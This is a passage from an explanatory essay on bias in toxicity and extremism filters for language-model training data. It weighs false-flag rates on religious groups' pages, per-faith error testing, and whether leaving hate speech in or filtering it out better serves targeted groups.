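Welbl and colleagues suggest that researchers may be able to avoid the trade-off between safety and fairness if they can build less biased classifiers. The search for extremist text in Dolma provides some evidence for this. Two language models both flagged 217 of 200,000 documents, and about half of these were extremist or hateful. The models therefore had a false-flag rate of about 0.05%, and wrongly flagged about one document for each correct one, compared with 22 in the example. If the filter in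 the example had the same false-flag rate and six in ten of its errors fell on the faith with 20,000 documents, that faith would lose about 320 documents, or 1.6%, instead of 30%.

A better classifier can therefore remove little writing by mistake even if it is just as biased. However, the search missed an unknown share of the harmful documents and required a large language model to process every page. Selecting pages with a list of terms first, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, would take less computation but would be harder for extremist text. Chen and colleagues also found that a high test score doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work on a real corpus.

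A filter's overall rate of false flags may also fall without helping the group it wrongly flags most often. In the example, a developer could eliminate every false flag except those on the one faith's documents. The overall rate would fall from 1% to 0.6%, but that faith would still lose 30% of its documents.

Developers therefore need separate error rates for each religion. The websites that Lucy and colleagues collected would be a good starting point, because a congregation's "about" page usually names its faith. Researchers could run a toxicity filter on other pages from churches, mosques, synagogues and temples, and read the ones it removed. About 800 harmless pages from each faith would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-flag rates of 1% and 3%. The sample would need to include sermons and commentary on violent passages, because almost any filter would look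 fair if tested only on event listings.

Xu and colleagues recommend better labels for the comments used to train classifiers, but warn that these labels cost more. They also note that the methods available in 2021 for correcting biased data were far from perfect. Language models that follow written instructions, like those in the Dolma search, depend less on labeled comments, though they also associate groups with violence in their own ways.

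### The harm of leaving hate speech in

Leaving the data unfiltered also affects the groups whose harmless pages a poor filter removes, because many hateful pages attack them. If a developer keeps those hateful pages, the model learns about Muslims, Jews or gay people partly from text written by people who hate them.

Welbl and colleagues found signs that filtering can benefit a group whose writing it removes. People rated the toxicity of the models' continuations of tweets on a scale from 0 to 1. With the strictest filter, the average fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in white-aligned English. Each average came from only 100 continuations, so chance could explain much of both drops. If the drops are real, the filtered model would produce less toxic text for speakers of African American English, although it is also worse at their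 dialect.

Filtering also doesn't make the remaining text even-handed. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people in the final version of C4. The share of positive words was 73.2% near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was only 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and Al Jazeera articles had no gap. Adding sources that cover a group differently might therefore narrow such gaps more than deleting slurs would. The researchers caution that they haven't shown these differences cause bias in models.

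Whether a biased filter helps or hurts a faith may depend on the question a user asks. If 100 of the 500 harmful documents attack the faith with 20,000 documents, the filter removes 90 of those attacks and 6,000 of the faith's own documents, or 67 for each attack. Even so, attacks fall from 0.5% to 0.07% of the two groups combined. For general questions about the faith, the mixture formula therefore predicts a model that is less hostile but knows less.

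The result can be different for questions about violence. Suppose that, of 1,000 pages quoting the Sword Verse, 800 are commentaries and 200 are polemics. The filter removes 70% of the commentaries, because they are long and discuss killing in detail, but only half of the polemics, because many are short and politely worded. That leaves 240 commentaries and 100 polemics, so the share of polemics rises from 20% to 29%. This share rises whenever the filter removes commentaries at a higher rate than polemics. A developer could test for this before training by running the filter on a few hundred pages of each kind.
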